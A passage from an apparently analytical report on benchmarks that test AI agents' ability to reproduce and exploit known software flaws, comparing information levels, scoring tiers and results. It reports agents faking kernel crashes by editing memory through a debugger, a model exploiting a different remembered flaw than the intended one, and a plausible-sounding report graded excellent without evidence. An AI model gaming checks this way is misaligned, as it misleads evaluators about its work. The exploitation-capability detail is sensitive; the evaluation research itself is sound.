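A program can compare the file and function the agent names with those in the fix. It should accept several answers, because developers sometimes repair a flaw some distance from the code that causes it. The condition is harder to score, since two correct explanations may share few words. The tester could ask the agent to predict which of several inputs will violate the condition. Given palettes of 700, 768, 769 and 2,000 bytes, an agent that has identified the missing check will pick the last two. An agent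 that has identified only that "the palette is too big" may get the boundary wrong. An AI judge could also score the written explanation, but it would need the same kind of validation as ExploitGym's judges.

The tester should collect the agent's answer about the bug's location and cause before the agent's first crash, because a sanitizer report from a successful crash may name the function. Being asked these questions could also help an agent organize its work, which is a reason to ask them at every level. Once the agent has the source diff, it can read the file and function almost directly from it, so only its answers about the condition and trigger are very informative.

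ExploitBench records whether the submitted input ran the function and lines that the fix changed. This can partly substitute for a written answer, but it is weak evidence that the AI understood the code, because any ordinary image with a palette would run the decoder's faulty copy operation.

Scoring detection and exploitation separately can also change which agent looks strongest. EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, contains 120 flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex led on exploitation, with 72%, while Claude Opus 4.6 led on detection, with 45.6%. Hints about a flaw's location raised exploit success from 63% to 96%. An exploit score alone would not have shown Claude Opus 4.6's lead in detection, although finding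 flaws in an audit is a broader task than locating one that an advisory has announced.

### ExploitBench

ExploitBench holds the information fixed and grades how far the agent gets. Lee and Brumley chose 41 known V8 flaws and gave agents the vulnerable source code, a short description, the source diff, and vulnerable and fixed builds. They supplied no reference crash input, but they left in the regression tests that came with many of the fixes. The benchmark therefore mixes two information levels, with and without a regression test, and its results don't separate them.

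The benchmark has 16 outcomes, which Lee and Brumley call flags, in five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest. The middle tiers involve V8's sandbox, a region of memory that confines JavaScript objects so that a flaw in the engine does not expose the rest of the process.

| Tier | Outcomes | How the grader checks them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The input runs the patched function; it runs the patched lines | A build that records which code ran |
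| 4 | The two builds end differently; a sanitizer reports misuse; the vulnerable build crashes and the fixed one exits cleanly | Runs on both builds |
| 3 | Four kinds of limited control over memory inside the sandbox | Tasks with random objects and values |
| 2 | Five kinds of access outside it, including reading and writing anywhere in the process | Tasks with random values, and checks on reported addresses |
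| 1 | Control over what the program executes next; running code of the agent's choice | A random destination, and a random label that ordinary JavaScript can't set |

The grader tests what the agent's code can do, without using an AI judge. For example, to test whether an agent can read memory, the grader stores a random number and checks whether the agent's code returns it. It repeats these tests in three rounds with different memory layouts and gives credit only if all three succeed. Values copied from an earlier run therefore fail, as do exploits that work only some of the time.

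Each run lasts up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning plus one tool call. Lee and Brumley limited turns because a time limit would penalize models with slow servers, and a cost limit would penalize expensive ones. They ran each model three times on each flaw and credited the model with every outcome it achieved in any of the three runs. For each model, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws led to at least one outcome in tiers 5 to 2, and how many let the model run its own code.

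| Model | Tier 5 | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
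| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview was the only model tested that the public couldn't use. The tier 5 column is not very informative, since every model could see in the diff where the flaw was. The higher tiers distinguish models that would score similarly on crashes alone. Opus 4.7 triggered 24 flaws and Mythos Preview triggered 37, but Opus never got outside the sandbox.

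A crash isn't a necessary first step, either. In one Mythos Preview run that Lee and Brumley trace, the agent had limited control over memory before it produced a qualifying crash. A benchmark that required a crash before grading anything else could miss some of this progress.

The total of 18 successes depends on how many runs are counted. For the median flaw among the 18, two of the three runs reached code execution, so a single attempt at each flaw would have produced fewer successes. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports 21 successes out of 41 when it includes a second set of three runs, in which the software automatically prompted the model to keep working or submit what it had.

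Those prompts had mixed effects on the public models. GPT-5.5 reached tier 3 on 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. With OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, GPT-5.5 also achieved code execution on one flaw. Lee and Brumley argue that the public models lacked the reasoning they needed, not the turns, because their failed runs didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. This explanation is plausible for the upper tiers, where the prompts made almost no difference. But GPT-5.5's gain at tier 3 suggests that some of its failures there came from stopping too soon or not submitting its work.

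By September 2026, models were scoring far higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the May results, because OpenAI combined the outcomes of five attempts at each flaw and gave full marks if any attempt achieved code execution. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard's main measure averages the share of outcomes achieved across runs. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that Mythos Preview led on that measure in May with 9.90 of 16, or 62%. But OpenAI's more generous counting can't explain a perfect score by itself, since Astra had to achieve code execution at least once on each of the 41 targets.

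A model can pass the automatic checks without using the intended flaw. OpenAI found that in one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different known V8 flaw and achieved code execution with that one. The checks correctly verified the outcome but could not identify which flaw had produced it. This is a counterexample to Lee and Brumley's argument that their checks make a separate review of which flaw was used unnecessary.

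OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws had inflated the score, so it built a newer set from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it. Memorization probably explains part of the drop, but the new flaws may also be harder. The scoring may differ too, because OpenAI discusses this result in terms of code execution rates, which would give no credit for partial progress. Astra also used two previously unknown flaws during this test, so evaluators need to check which flaw the agent exploited even when the test set is new.

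*ExploitBench*, a repository that adapts the 41 tasks to the Inspect AI testing framework, uses a revised version of the test environments. Such revisions can affect comparisons over time, so reports should give the environment version with each score. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits* (2026), Brumley also warned against extending the results to other software, since attacks on a web application, for example, might give different results.

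### Grading information and outcomes together

A test can vary the information given to the AI and also grade several outcomes. The table below shows where three existing benchmarks fit in this design. A dash means that none of the three scores that combination of information and outcome.

| Information given | Location and cause | Crash | Partial control | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory or similar description | – | CyberGym level 1 | – | – |
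| Source diff added | Location given | CyberGym level 3; ExploitBench tier 4 | ExploitBench tiers 3 and 2 | ExploitBench tier 1 |
| Regression test also added | Location given | ExploitBench, for fixes that include a test | As for a crash | As for a crash |
| Description and crash input | – | Crash given | – | ExploitGym |

Each row of the table shows how far an agent gets with the same information, and each column shows how information affects one outcome. Results from different benchmarks can't be combined to fill the table, because the benchmarks use different flaws, budgets and software, and CyberGym's level 3 also includes a crash trace. A single test that filled it would need to run the same agent on the same flaws in every row.

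Adding another measure of success takes much less work than adding another information level. Each new level requires another full set of runs, while one run can supply a written explanation, a crash and an exploit to grade separately. Suppose an agent tries 40 exploitable flaws. With the advisory, it triggers crashes for 12 and achieves code execution on three. With the diff, it triggers crashes for 30 and achieves code execution on four. The diff greatly increases crashes but barely increases code execution, and a test that graded only one of these outcomes would miss that difference.

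## Tests that give only an advisory

In these tests, the agent gets the vulnerable source code and a few sentences about the flaw. It has to search the code for places that fit the description, form a hypothesis about what is wrong there, and build an input that reaches the suspect code and triggers the flaw. CyberGym's version of this task is level 1 of the benchmark's four levels, and *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* calls it the most realistic of them, because a developer handling a bug report is often in the same position. It is less realistic for an attacker, who could usually read the fix too.

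Wang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-4.1 learned a file format from a sample image. The agent searched for the function named in the description, read how it handles one type of block, and built an image in which that block was too short. That image caused no crash, but the agent added one byte and the next attempt worked. Because the description named the function, the agent had little searching to do, and the run mainly tested whether it could build a file in an unfamiliar format.

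Searching the code matters more when the description is vague, since the median CyberGym project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. But the agents of 2025 also had serious trouble building the input. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on only about 10% of the flaws whose known crash input was longer than 100 bytes, and such flaws make up 65.7% of the benchmark. Long inputs tend to go with complicated file formats, although the flaws in those programs may also be harder to understand.

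### Differences in wording

CyberGym's descriptions have a median length of 24 words, and the longest has 158. Length matters less than which facts the text includes. For the invented image decoder, a vendor could truthfully publish any of these:

| Advisory text | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|
| "Memory corruption. Severity: high." | The component, the function, the condition and the input |
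| "Memory corruption in the image decoder." | The function, the condition and the input |
| "Buffer overflow when the image decoder reads a colour palette." | The exact condition and the input |
| "The palette function copies a block without checking that it fits in 768 bytes." | The input |

The same agent could fail with the shortest advisory and pass with the longest, without being any better at security work. Real advisories fall all along this range. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one from the US government's National Vulnerability Database for a WordPress plugin. It gives the affected versions and the type of mistake, a missing permission check, but doesn't name the "multiple functions" affected.

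One remedy is to write every advisory to the same template. *AgentCyberRange* does this for its web attacks, giving the agent first only the target's address, then also the vulnerable pages, and then also the type of flaw on each page. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) likewise varies the information from none, where the agent must find an unknown flaw, to enough to exploit a specific one. A template makes cases comparable but discards the vendors' wording, which people actually have to work from.

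The alternative is to keep each advisory's original text and score its detail, for example with one point each for naming the component, the function, the type of flaw, the condition and the trigger. The tester reports success separately for each score. Suppose an agent passes 80% of the cases with four points and 20% of those with one. Its average success rate would depend mostly on how many advisories of each kind the tester included.

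An advisory can also be wrong. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked the materials for all 1,507 CyberGym tasks against each task's crash report. In 14 tasks, the description was misleading but the fix was correct. One of these descriptions, for the network analysis library nDPI, named the wrong function. In 110 tasks, both the description and the fix pointed to a different flaw from the one in the crash report. In another 27, the description was broad enough to fit a second flaw that was still present in the supposedly fixed version. An agent that followed such a description could crash both versions and fail the task. Two language model passes produced most of these labels, but people who reviewed a sample of 90 without seeing the labels changed only two.

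### Early tests with and without a description

The best-known early result comes from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024), which gave a GPT-4 agent five attempts at each of 15 known flaws, mostly in web applications. With the CVE description, the agent exploited 13 flaws (87%) at least once, though only 40% of runs succeeded. Without the description, it exploited one (7%). Nine other models failed on every flaw even with the description. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since the agent exploited nine of the 11 flaws that were newer than GPT-4's training data. However, the agent had web search, so it may have found information about some flaws that the description didn't contain.

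Fang and colleagues' breakdown of their results casts some doubt on their conclusion that finding a flaw is harder for the agent than exploiting it. Without the CVE description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four, based on its success rate with the description. The description probably also helped with later steps by giving details of the vulnerable page or parameter, which the agent would lack even after guessing the flaw correctly. Without the description, the agent also tended to keep trying variations of one type of attack instead of switching to another. It took almost as many actions without the description (21) as with it (24).

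CVE-Bench repeated the comparison in 2025 with 40 critical flaws in web applications. Agents in the zero-day setting knew only the target and the permitted goals, while those in the one-day setting also got the flaw's description from a vulnerability database. According to the paper's results section, agents running on GPT-4o exploited up to 13% of the flaws without the description and up to 25% with it. The introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

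One of the three agents, AutoGPT, did better without the description. CVE-Bench accepts any of eight outcomes, such as logging in as the administrator or reading a protected database table, regardless of which flaw the agent exploits. Zhu and colleagues report that AutoGPT, when free to explore, sometimes found easier flaws than the described ones. In a payroll application, for instance, the described flaw was on an inner page, but AutoGPT got in through the login form. A description can therefore lower the score by directing the agent to a harder target.

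In CyberGym, giving GPT-4.1 a description of the flaw raised its success rate from 3.5% to 9.4%, but this gain also looks weaker on recent flaws. On the 142 flaws disclosed after the model's training cutoff, it succeeded on five without the description and eight with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Current results without a description

The strongest models can now find many flaws without a description. *CyberBench* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, was last updated on 5 November. It includes 60 tasks in which the agent gets the source code and the compiled program, but no description or crash input, and must produce an input that passes the differential crash test. The flaws are newer than CyberGym's, though models trained in 2026 may have seen some of the fixes.

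Vals AI's overall score combines these tasks with 56 repair tasks. A model called Wonder leads with 80.36%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 77.98% and Gemini 4 Argon with 77.86%. The published totals fit a plain average of the two tracks. If that is how Vals AI calculates them, Wonder must have completed either 45 crash tasks and 48 repairs, or all 60 crash tasks and 34 repairs. Either way, it would have produced valid crash inputs for at least three-quarters of the flaws. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% in 2025 on different tasks, but the choice of flaws alone can't explain a difference this large.

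Low scores in the table can also be misleading, because Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra with code execution on every ExploitBench target, yet it got 41.07% here, far below small models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 (75.48%). Astra probably refused many of the tasks, so its score is poor evidence that it is bad at finding flaws.

### CyberGym level 1 from 2025 to 2026

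CyberGym shows how fast agents have improved when they do get a description.

| Date | System | Level 1 score |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.9% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% |
| Late 2025 | depthfirst's agent system | About 53% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.5% |
| August 2026 | Sangfor AI | 93.2% |
| August 2026 | TrendAI's AESIR | 97.0% |
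| September 2026 | Dream's Hercules and Hero | 96.6% |
| November 2026 | GLM-5.3, run by Ding and Wu | 85.3% |

Most of these figures come from companies describing their own products. TrendAI (2026), a security company, announced its first place on 26 August. Nine days later, The National's *Dream says its platform has been ranked 'most powerful cyber-defence AI' globally* (2026) reported that a rival, Dream, also called itself the top performer, with a slightly lower score. The scores are also hard to compare because the systems may have been tested under different conditions. On the official leaderboard, Wang and colleagues list the number of attempts per task and count a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The GLM-5.3 result is more informative than most because outside researchers ran the model and documented the conditions: one attempt per task, up to four hours, no web search,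 and no feedback from the fixed build.

Both better models and better software around them contributed to the rise. In *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the security company depthfirst describes reaching about 53%, mainly by improving the agent's tools and working environment, when earlier results topped out at around 28%. Anthropic then reported 50% for Opus 4.5, and within months Mythos Preview was far ahead of both. Anthropic's reported scores rose by 33 points between two of its models, which doesn't fit TrendAI's argument that a better model adds a few percentage points and a better system adds 50.

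### Saturation and noise

depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that the level no longer separates the best systems. Developers have had a fixed, public set of tasks to optimize for, and several now report more than 90%. depthfirst adds that some of the remaining failures reflect faults in the benchmark, such as descriptions that don't match the fix, so the difference between 90% and 95% may say little about real skill. The company has an interest in this conclusion, because it launched a competing benchmark in August, which it presents in depthfirst's *Introducing dfbench v1* (2026).

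Ding and Wu's audit provides an independent test of the argument. They found inconsistent materials in 338 tasks, or 22.4% of the benchmark. GLM-5.3 failed 221 tasks, including 104 of these 338. Its failure rate was 31% on the inconsistent tasks and 10% on the rest. The inconsistent tasks may also be harder for other reasons, but the difference is large enough to suggest that faulty materials cause a meaningful share of the failures.

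The errors can also raise the agent's score, which depthfirst's argument leaves out. Ding and Wu checked which flaw each of GLM-5.3's final inputs had triggered, using a language model for the cases that a simple comparison of crash reports couldn't settle. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed, 89 had triggered a different flaw, and for ten there was too little evidence to tell. In a task for the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, for example, the input crashed an unrelated part of the font code and passed only because the fixed version also happened to fix that problem. Counting only inputs shown to trigger the intended flaw lowers GLM-5.3's score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

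Conversely, only 20 of the 221 failed inputs had triggered the intended flaw and then also crashed the fixed build. Crediting all 20 would raise the stricter score to 80.1%, still below the official score. So for this model, the benchmark's errors raise the score more than they lower it. Nobody has independently validated the language model's labels for which flaw each input triggered, so the exact figures could change.

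TrendAI's 97% score also shows that noise doesn't impose the ceiling depthfirst suggests. The system failed only about 45 tasks, so it must have passed at least 290 of the 338 with inconsistent materials. Some of those passes may have used the wrong flaw. As depthfirst says, differences of a few points near the top mean little, but this is partly because the check accepts answers it should reject.

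### Solutions without AI

TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym* states that 30% of its roughly 1,460 solutions used no language model calls. Its system first tries fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs until one makes it crash, and turns to AI agents only if that fails. TrendAI reports that a fuzzer running for 60 seconds could solve tasks that took an AI agent 18 minutes and $6.

A fuzzer starting from nothing would be much slower. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which fuzzing took a median of 324 days to reveal flaws in the projects from which CyberGym draws its tasks. TrendAI's fuzzer started from a store of more than 15,500 inputs that had triggered earlier flaws in over 180 projects (CyberGym has 188). The system adds each successful input to the store and reuses it on later tasks in the same project. Because TrendAI developed the system over 60 rounds, some of the starting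 inputs may have come from other CyberGym tasks or from earlier attempts at the same tasks.

This means the 97% doesn't measure how well a new agent can work from an advisory, though the approach may be sensible for a product, since a security team would also reuse what it had learned. The fuzzing results also show that an input can pass level 1 even if nothing has interpreted the description or worked out the cause. A tester could find these cases by running a fuzzer on every task beforehand, using the project's ordinary sample files, and then report scores with and without the tasks the fuzzer solves.

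### Scoring the located flaw

A test can avoid the problem of building an input by asking the agent to report the flaw instead. *N-Day-Bench*, which the developer mufeedvh introduced in April 2026, does this with new cases each month. It takes recent advisories from GitHub and gives the model the project's code from just before the fix. One AI agent, the curator, reads the advisory and writes an answer key. The model under test, the finder, gets 24 shell commands to explore the code and then writes a report, which a third agent grades.

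The finder never sees the fix, but it gets a hint about the dangerous operation where the flaw takes effect. It has to trace how an attacker's input could get there, so the benchmark measures root-cause analysis more than an open search of the code. Of the grade, 30% is for matching the target flaw, 30% is for the reasoning from input to dangerous operation, and the rest is for impact, evidence and not overstating the finding.

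In the first run, five models scored between 68.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 83.9 (GPT-5.4), according to AI Beat. The run used 47 cases chosen from 1,000 advisories, so differences of a few points between models could be due to chance. Every case contained a flaw, so the run didn't measure how often the models report problems that don't exist.

The grading may be a bigger weakness. In the discussion of *N-Day-Bench* (mufeedvh, 2026), a reader who examined the published records found a case in which neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 located the file named in the prompt. GPT-5.4 stopped looking, and the grader marked the flaw as missed, but it rated Claude Opus 4.6 "excellent". Claude may have written a plausible report from the hint alone. One case doesn't show how common this is, but a crash test would not have passed a report that merely sounded right. Grading based on written reports needs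 at least a check that the agent opened the relevant code.

### Interpreting success and failure

An agent that triggers the intended flaw has worked out everything the advisory omitted. If the advisory was only "memory corruption in the image decoder", a pass is strong evidence that the agent can find a flaw in code, but if it included the function and condition, a pass mainly shows that the agent can build an input. Before drawing either conclusion, the tester has to rule out that the agent had memorized the fix or that a fuzzer could have found the crash blindly.

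Failure is much harder to interpret. The probability of success is roughly a product of the separate steps:

P(success) = P(locate) × P(understand, once located) × P(reach, once understood) × P(trigger, once reached).

An advisory-only score does not show why an agent failed. An agent that locates 40% of the flaws and exploits all of those would score 40%, as would one that locates and understands every flaw but can build a working input for only 40% of them. More information about location would greatly help the first agent but hardly help the second. Refusals or misleading descriptions could also produce the same score.

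The high scores of late 2026 also make information levels harder to compare. An agent that passes 85% of the cases with a description can gain at most 15 percentage points from the source diff, however much the diff would help it on harder flaws. To leave room for a measurable gain, testers now need to use terser advisories, choose harder flaws, or require an exploit instead of a crash.

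## Tests that give the source diff

An agent with the source diff doesn't have to search the whole program for the flaw, but knowing the flaw's location is not enough to trigger it. In ExploitBench, models that almost always reached the patched code each triggered between 5 and 37 of the 41 flaws.

Most other benchmarks can't isolate what the diff contributes. In CyberGym, Wang and colleagues provide it only along with a description and a crash trace. In ExploitGym, the patch is a separate material, but Wang, Schiller and colleagues withhold it by default. The best evidence comes from two 2026 studies, Anthropic's test on Firefox and a University of California, Riverside test on the Linux kernel, which both start from the fix and give no crash trace.

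### What the changed lines leave open

A flaw is easier to exploit from a diff when the fix adds a missing check. In the invented image decoder, the new check shows where the flaw is and which lengths trigger it. Suppose the flaw were instead a use-after-free, in which the decoder released the palette's memory too early, and the developers fixed it by moving the release a few lines down. The diff would show the move, but the agent would have to work out which code still used the palette after its release and what kind of image makes that code run.

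In their Linux test, Pu and colleagues found a large difference between these two kinds of flaw. Their stronger agent triggered 14 of the 16 flaws in which the kernel accessed memory outside the intended area, but only 42 of the 82 in which it used or released memory it had already released. The difference remained after they accounted for flaws that depend on timing, which are even harder to trigger.

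A diff often changes an internal function, which an attacker has to reach from outside the program. Tran and colleagues studied this problem with 190 flaws in npm packages, reusable pieces of JavaScript code. Their system, PoCEvolve, gets the fixing commit and the vulnerable package but no report on the flaw. In one library, deeply, the fix was in an internal function. Several early attempts called parts of the library that never reached it, and the system succeeded only after it switched to the main public function. In another library, Immer, the system never found the right entry point. It settled on the library's best-known function, which looked plausible, and the feedback after each failure didn't reveal the mistake.

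Better models fail much less often on these packages. When Tran and colleagues prompted a model with the commit and the package, GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 19.5% of the flaws and Qwen3.7-Plus on 77.9%. PoCEvolve, which revises its own prompts after failures, raised Qwen's figure to 85.3%. Memorization may account for some of these successes, since the flaws Tran and colleagues discuss in detail date from 2018 to 2021. They argue that memorized answers would help their baselines equally, which would keep the comparison between methods fair, but memorization could still inflate all the success rates.

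### Fixes far from the fault or buried in other changes

Developers don't always put a fix where the program crashes. *Localizing Patch Points From One Exploit* (2020) examined 43 CVEs and found that developers had patched a different place in about 44% of them. *ContraFix* (2026) describes such a case in the multimedia software GPAC, which crashed when it used a faulty command buffer. The developers repaired an earlier step that should have undone a change. An agent repairing a flaw has to trace the crash back to its cause, while an agent studying an n-day has to work from the repair to the misuse it prevents.

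The same flaw can also have several valid fixes, and the choice of fix affects how much the diff reveals. *MemRepair* (2026), which tests an AI repair system, found that human developers often changed a shared low-level function, while the system tended to block the bad input in the code that called it. The developers of the invented decoder could have put a general length check in the code that reads all 30 kinds of block. The diff would then not mention the palette, and the agent would have to find out which kind of block could do any damage.

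Other fixes are hard to spot because the same commit contains unrelated changes. *Code Change Intention, Development Artifact and History Vulnerability* (2025) gives an example in which only two of 164 changed lines dealt with the vulnerability. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that 22% to 38% of the changed lines in bug-fixing commits contribute to the fix. Much of the rest is documentation and tests, and within the program's own code the share is at least 60%. The 2020 estimates are for bugs in general, and the shares may be higher or lower for security fixes. Still, they suggest that a tester can remove much of the unrelated material by leaving out documentation and test files, without judging which lines of code matter.

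### Firefox: 18 fixes without their tests

Xiao and colleagues chose 18 security fixes to SpiderMonkey, Firefox's JavaScript engine, that Mozilla shipped in February and March 2026. The agent worked in a container with a shell, a text editor and no internet access. For each fix, it received the public diff with the regression test removed, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and two sanitizer builds of the engine, one from the release before the fix and one from the release containing it. The researchers withheld the advisory text, the reporter's crash input and everything else in Mozilla's restricted ticket.

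They gave six Anthropic models three runs at each flaw, with a limit of three million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per run. A run succeeded if its input passed the differential crash test. Claude Opus 4.5 triggered two of the 18 flaws, Opus 4.8 triggered 11 and Claude Mythos Preview triggered 14. A separate experiment tested whether the models could write exploits starting from these crash inputs.

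Mythos Preview was also faster. In its quickest successful run for each flaw, it produced the first crash input in about 12 minutes and 13 within 40 minutes. Opus 4.8 needed about twice as long to reach 11. The last of Mythos Preview's 14 took roughly three hours, so a one-hour limit would have excluded it.

Xiao and colleagues then did 50 runs on each flaw with each of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws in all 50 runs, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each triggered only one in all 50. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 therefore differ much more in reliability than in their totals of 14 and 11.

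A best-of-three count can hide differences between information levels, because extra material may mainly make success more reliable. A model that triggers a flaw in 60% of its runs has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in three (1 − 0.4³). If extra material raised its success rate to 100%, the best-of-three count would hardly change. To measure how much a material helps, testers should report the share of runs that succeed, even if they can't do 50 runs per flaw.

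A pass may not confirm the intended flaw, although Xiao and colleagues say it does. The two builds are whole releases, and 15 of the 18 fixes shipped in Firefox 148, so an input that triggered one of those 15 flaws would probably also pass for any of the other 14. The diff makes such mix-ups less likely by pointing the agent at particular code.

The study also used only one information level, so it can't show how much the diff helped. The researchers could easily have added a baseline by running the same agents with just the source code, the vulnerable build, and the component name and severity rating, which are about as informative as a terse advisory.

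### Linux: 100 fixes from KernelCTF

Pu and colleagues' system, K-REPRO, needs only the identifier of a fixing commit. Ordinary scripts extract the fix and build the Linux kernel as it stood one commit earlier, with a sanitizer switched on. The agent then reads the source code, writes test programs and runs them in a virtual machine. It can inspect the kernel with a debugger but can't use the internet. The 100 flaws tested come from KernelCTF, so people had already exploited all of them.

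GPT-5.1 Codex Max, at a very high reasoning setting, triggered 56% of the flaws, and GPT-5.1 Codex, at a medium setting, triggered 47%. Each run could last ten hours, but all of Codex Max's successes came within 34 minutes, at an average cost of $2.49. A second run with Codex Max triggered seven flaws that it had missed in the first. A third run on the remaining failures triggered one more, for a total of 64, and further runs added none.

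K-REPRO counts any kernel crash as a success and doesn't run the input on a patched kernel. To make up for this, Pu and colleagues inspected Codex Max's successful runs by hand and confirmed that the crashes came from the intended flaws. They also found four cases in which an agent had used the debugger to change the kernel's memory or call its functions directly, which produced a fake crash. They counted these as failures and added rules to detect this in their other runs.

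Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results. Both models' training data ended on 30 September 2024, and developers submitted 42 of the 100 fixes after that date. Codex Max triggered 58.6% of the flaws with earlier fixes and 52.4% of those with later fixes, while GPT-5.1 Codex triggered 48.3% and 45.2%. The two groups contained similar shares of timing-dependent flaws and of the main flaw types. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with so few flaws, Codex Max's results are also consistent with a true drop of about 25 percentage points.

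Pu and colleagues also compared K-REPRO with SyzDirect, a fuzzer that uses the diff mostly as a location, favouring inputs that get closer to the changed code. In its developers' own tests, SyzDirect triggered 42 of 100 kernel flaws, with ten runs of up to 24 hours for each. K-REPRO triggered 57 of the 85 flaws from that set that Pu and colleagues could rebuild, in about 17 minutes per success. Even if all of SyzDirect's successes were among those 85, its rate would be 49%, against K-REPRO's 67%. The flaws also suited SyzDirect, since another fuzzer had originally found them. Knowing the location clearly helps a lot, but an agent that can interpret the fix does better.

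### Commit messages as a separate material

A fix usually comes with a message from the developer, and tests that give the agent the patch may or may not include that message. Pu and colleagues repeated their test with the code changes but no messages. Codex Max's success rate fell from 56% to 39% and GPT-5.1 Codex's from 47% to 36%. Both drops were statistically significant in a paired test. The researchers had told the agents not to look up the messages, and they checked the run records and found that the agents hadn't.

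They also sorted the messages by how much each disclosed. The table gives the number of flaws each model triggered with and without the message.

| What the message disclosed | Flaws | Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a flaw that anyone could trigger | 13 | 6 → 6 | 3 → 4 |
| A flaw, but no steps for triggering it | 79 | 44 → 29 | 38 → 28 |
| A flaw and the steps for triggering it | 8 | 6 → 4 | 6 → 4 |

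With the messages, Codex Max succeeded on 46% of the flaws in the top row, 56% in the middle row and 75% in the bottom row. Without them, the rates were 46%, 37% and 50%, so the flaws in the lower rows don't look much easier in themselves. That makes it less likely that the rates rose with the messages only because developers write more about flaws that are easy to trigger. The top and bottom rows contain too few flaws to support a firmer conclusion.

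The middle row is the most useful for judging what the diff leaves out. The messages in that row acknowledge the flaw and often give some information about its cause, but don't explain how to exploit it. They still raised Codex Max's success rate by 19 points. The agents already had the complete code change, so without the messages they must often have failed to work out from the code what a few sentences would have told them.

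Tests differ in how they handle the commit message. Xiao and colleagues don't list it among the materials in the Firefox study. CyberGym gives the agent most of the message's information at level 1, in reworded form, so adding the diff appears to help less than it would if the agent had started with only a terse vendor notice. A tester should therefore state whether the diff level includes the commit message and, if possible, run the test with and without it.

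### Why agents with the diff still failed

When an agent fails with the diff, its input may never have reached the changed code. Pu and colleagues could partly check this because the agents often set debugger breakpoints, which pause the kernel at a chosen line. Codex Max set breakpoints for 62 of the 100 flaws, and the kernel reached at least one breakpoint for 59 of them. The kernel reached a breakpoint in all 29 of Codex Max's failed runs with breakpoints, compared with 18 of 22 for GPT-5.1 Codex.

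Pu and colleagues conclude that reaching the code is usually not the obstacle. That seems right for many of the failures, but the data have gaps. Codex Max set no breakpoints in 15 of its 44 failed runs, and those may be the runs in which it was most lost. The agents also chose their own breakpoints, so one that misunderstood the flaw could reach its chosen line without getting near the vulnerable code.

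The debugger did little to correct the agents' wrong ideas. Removing it lowered Codex Max's success rate by one point and left GPT-5.1 Codex's unchanged. In ten successful runs that the researchers read in detail, the agents mostly used the debugger to confirm what they already believed.

They also examined 13 flaws that no agent had triggered in any version of the experiment and for which KernelCTF had published a technical write-up. In three cases, a problem with the test environment caused the failure, for example because the kernel's settings differed from those the flaw needed. In two, the agent couldn't hit a very short timing window. In the other eight, the agent had a wrong or incomplete account of the root cause. These 13 flaws are the hardest in the set, so the proportions may not hold for flaws that an agent triggers only on some attempts.

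One of the eight involved Netfilter, the part of the kernel that filters network traffic. It keeps "sets", which hold values such as addresses, and "chains", which are lists of filtering rules. The fix blocked one way of deactivating a set, and the commit message also mentioned sets. The agent reasonably concluded that the kernel was using a set after releasing its memory, and focused on triggering that bug. The published exploit shows that the corrupted object was a chain, but neither the diff nor the message mentioned chains. The agent failed in every version of the experiment. A test that scored only localization would still have given it full marks, because it went to exactly the code that the developers changed.

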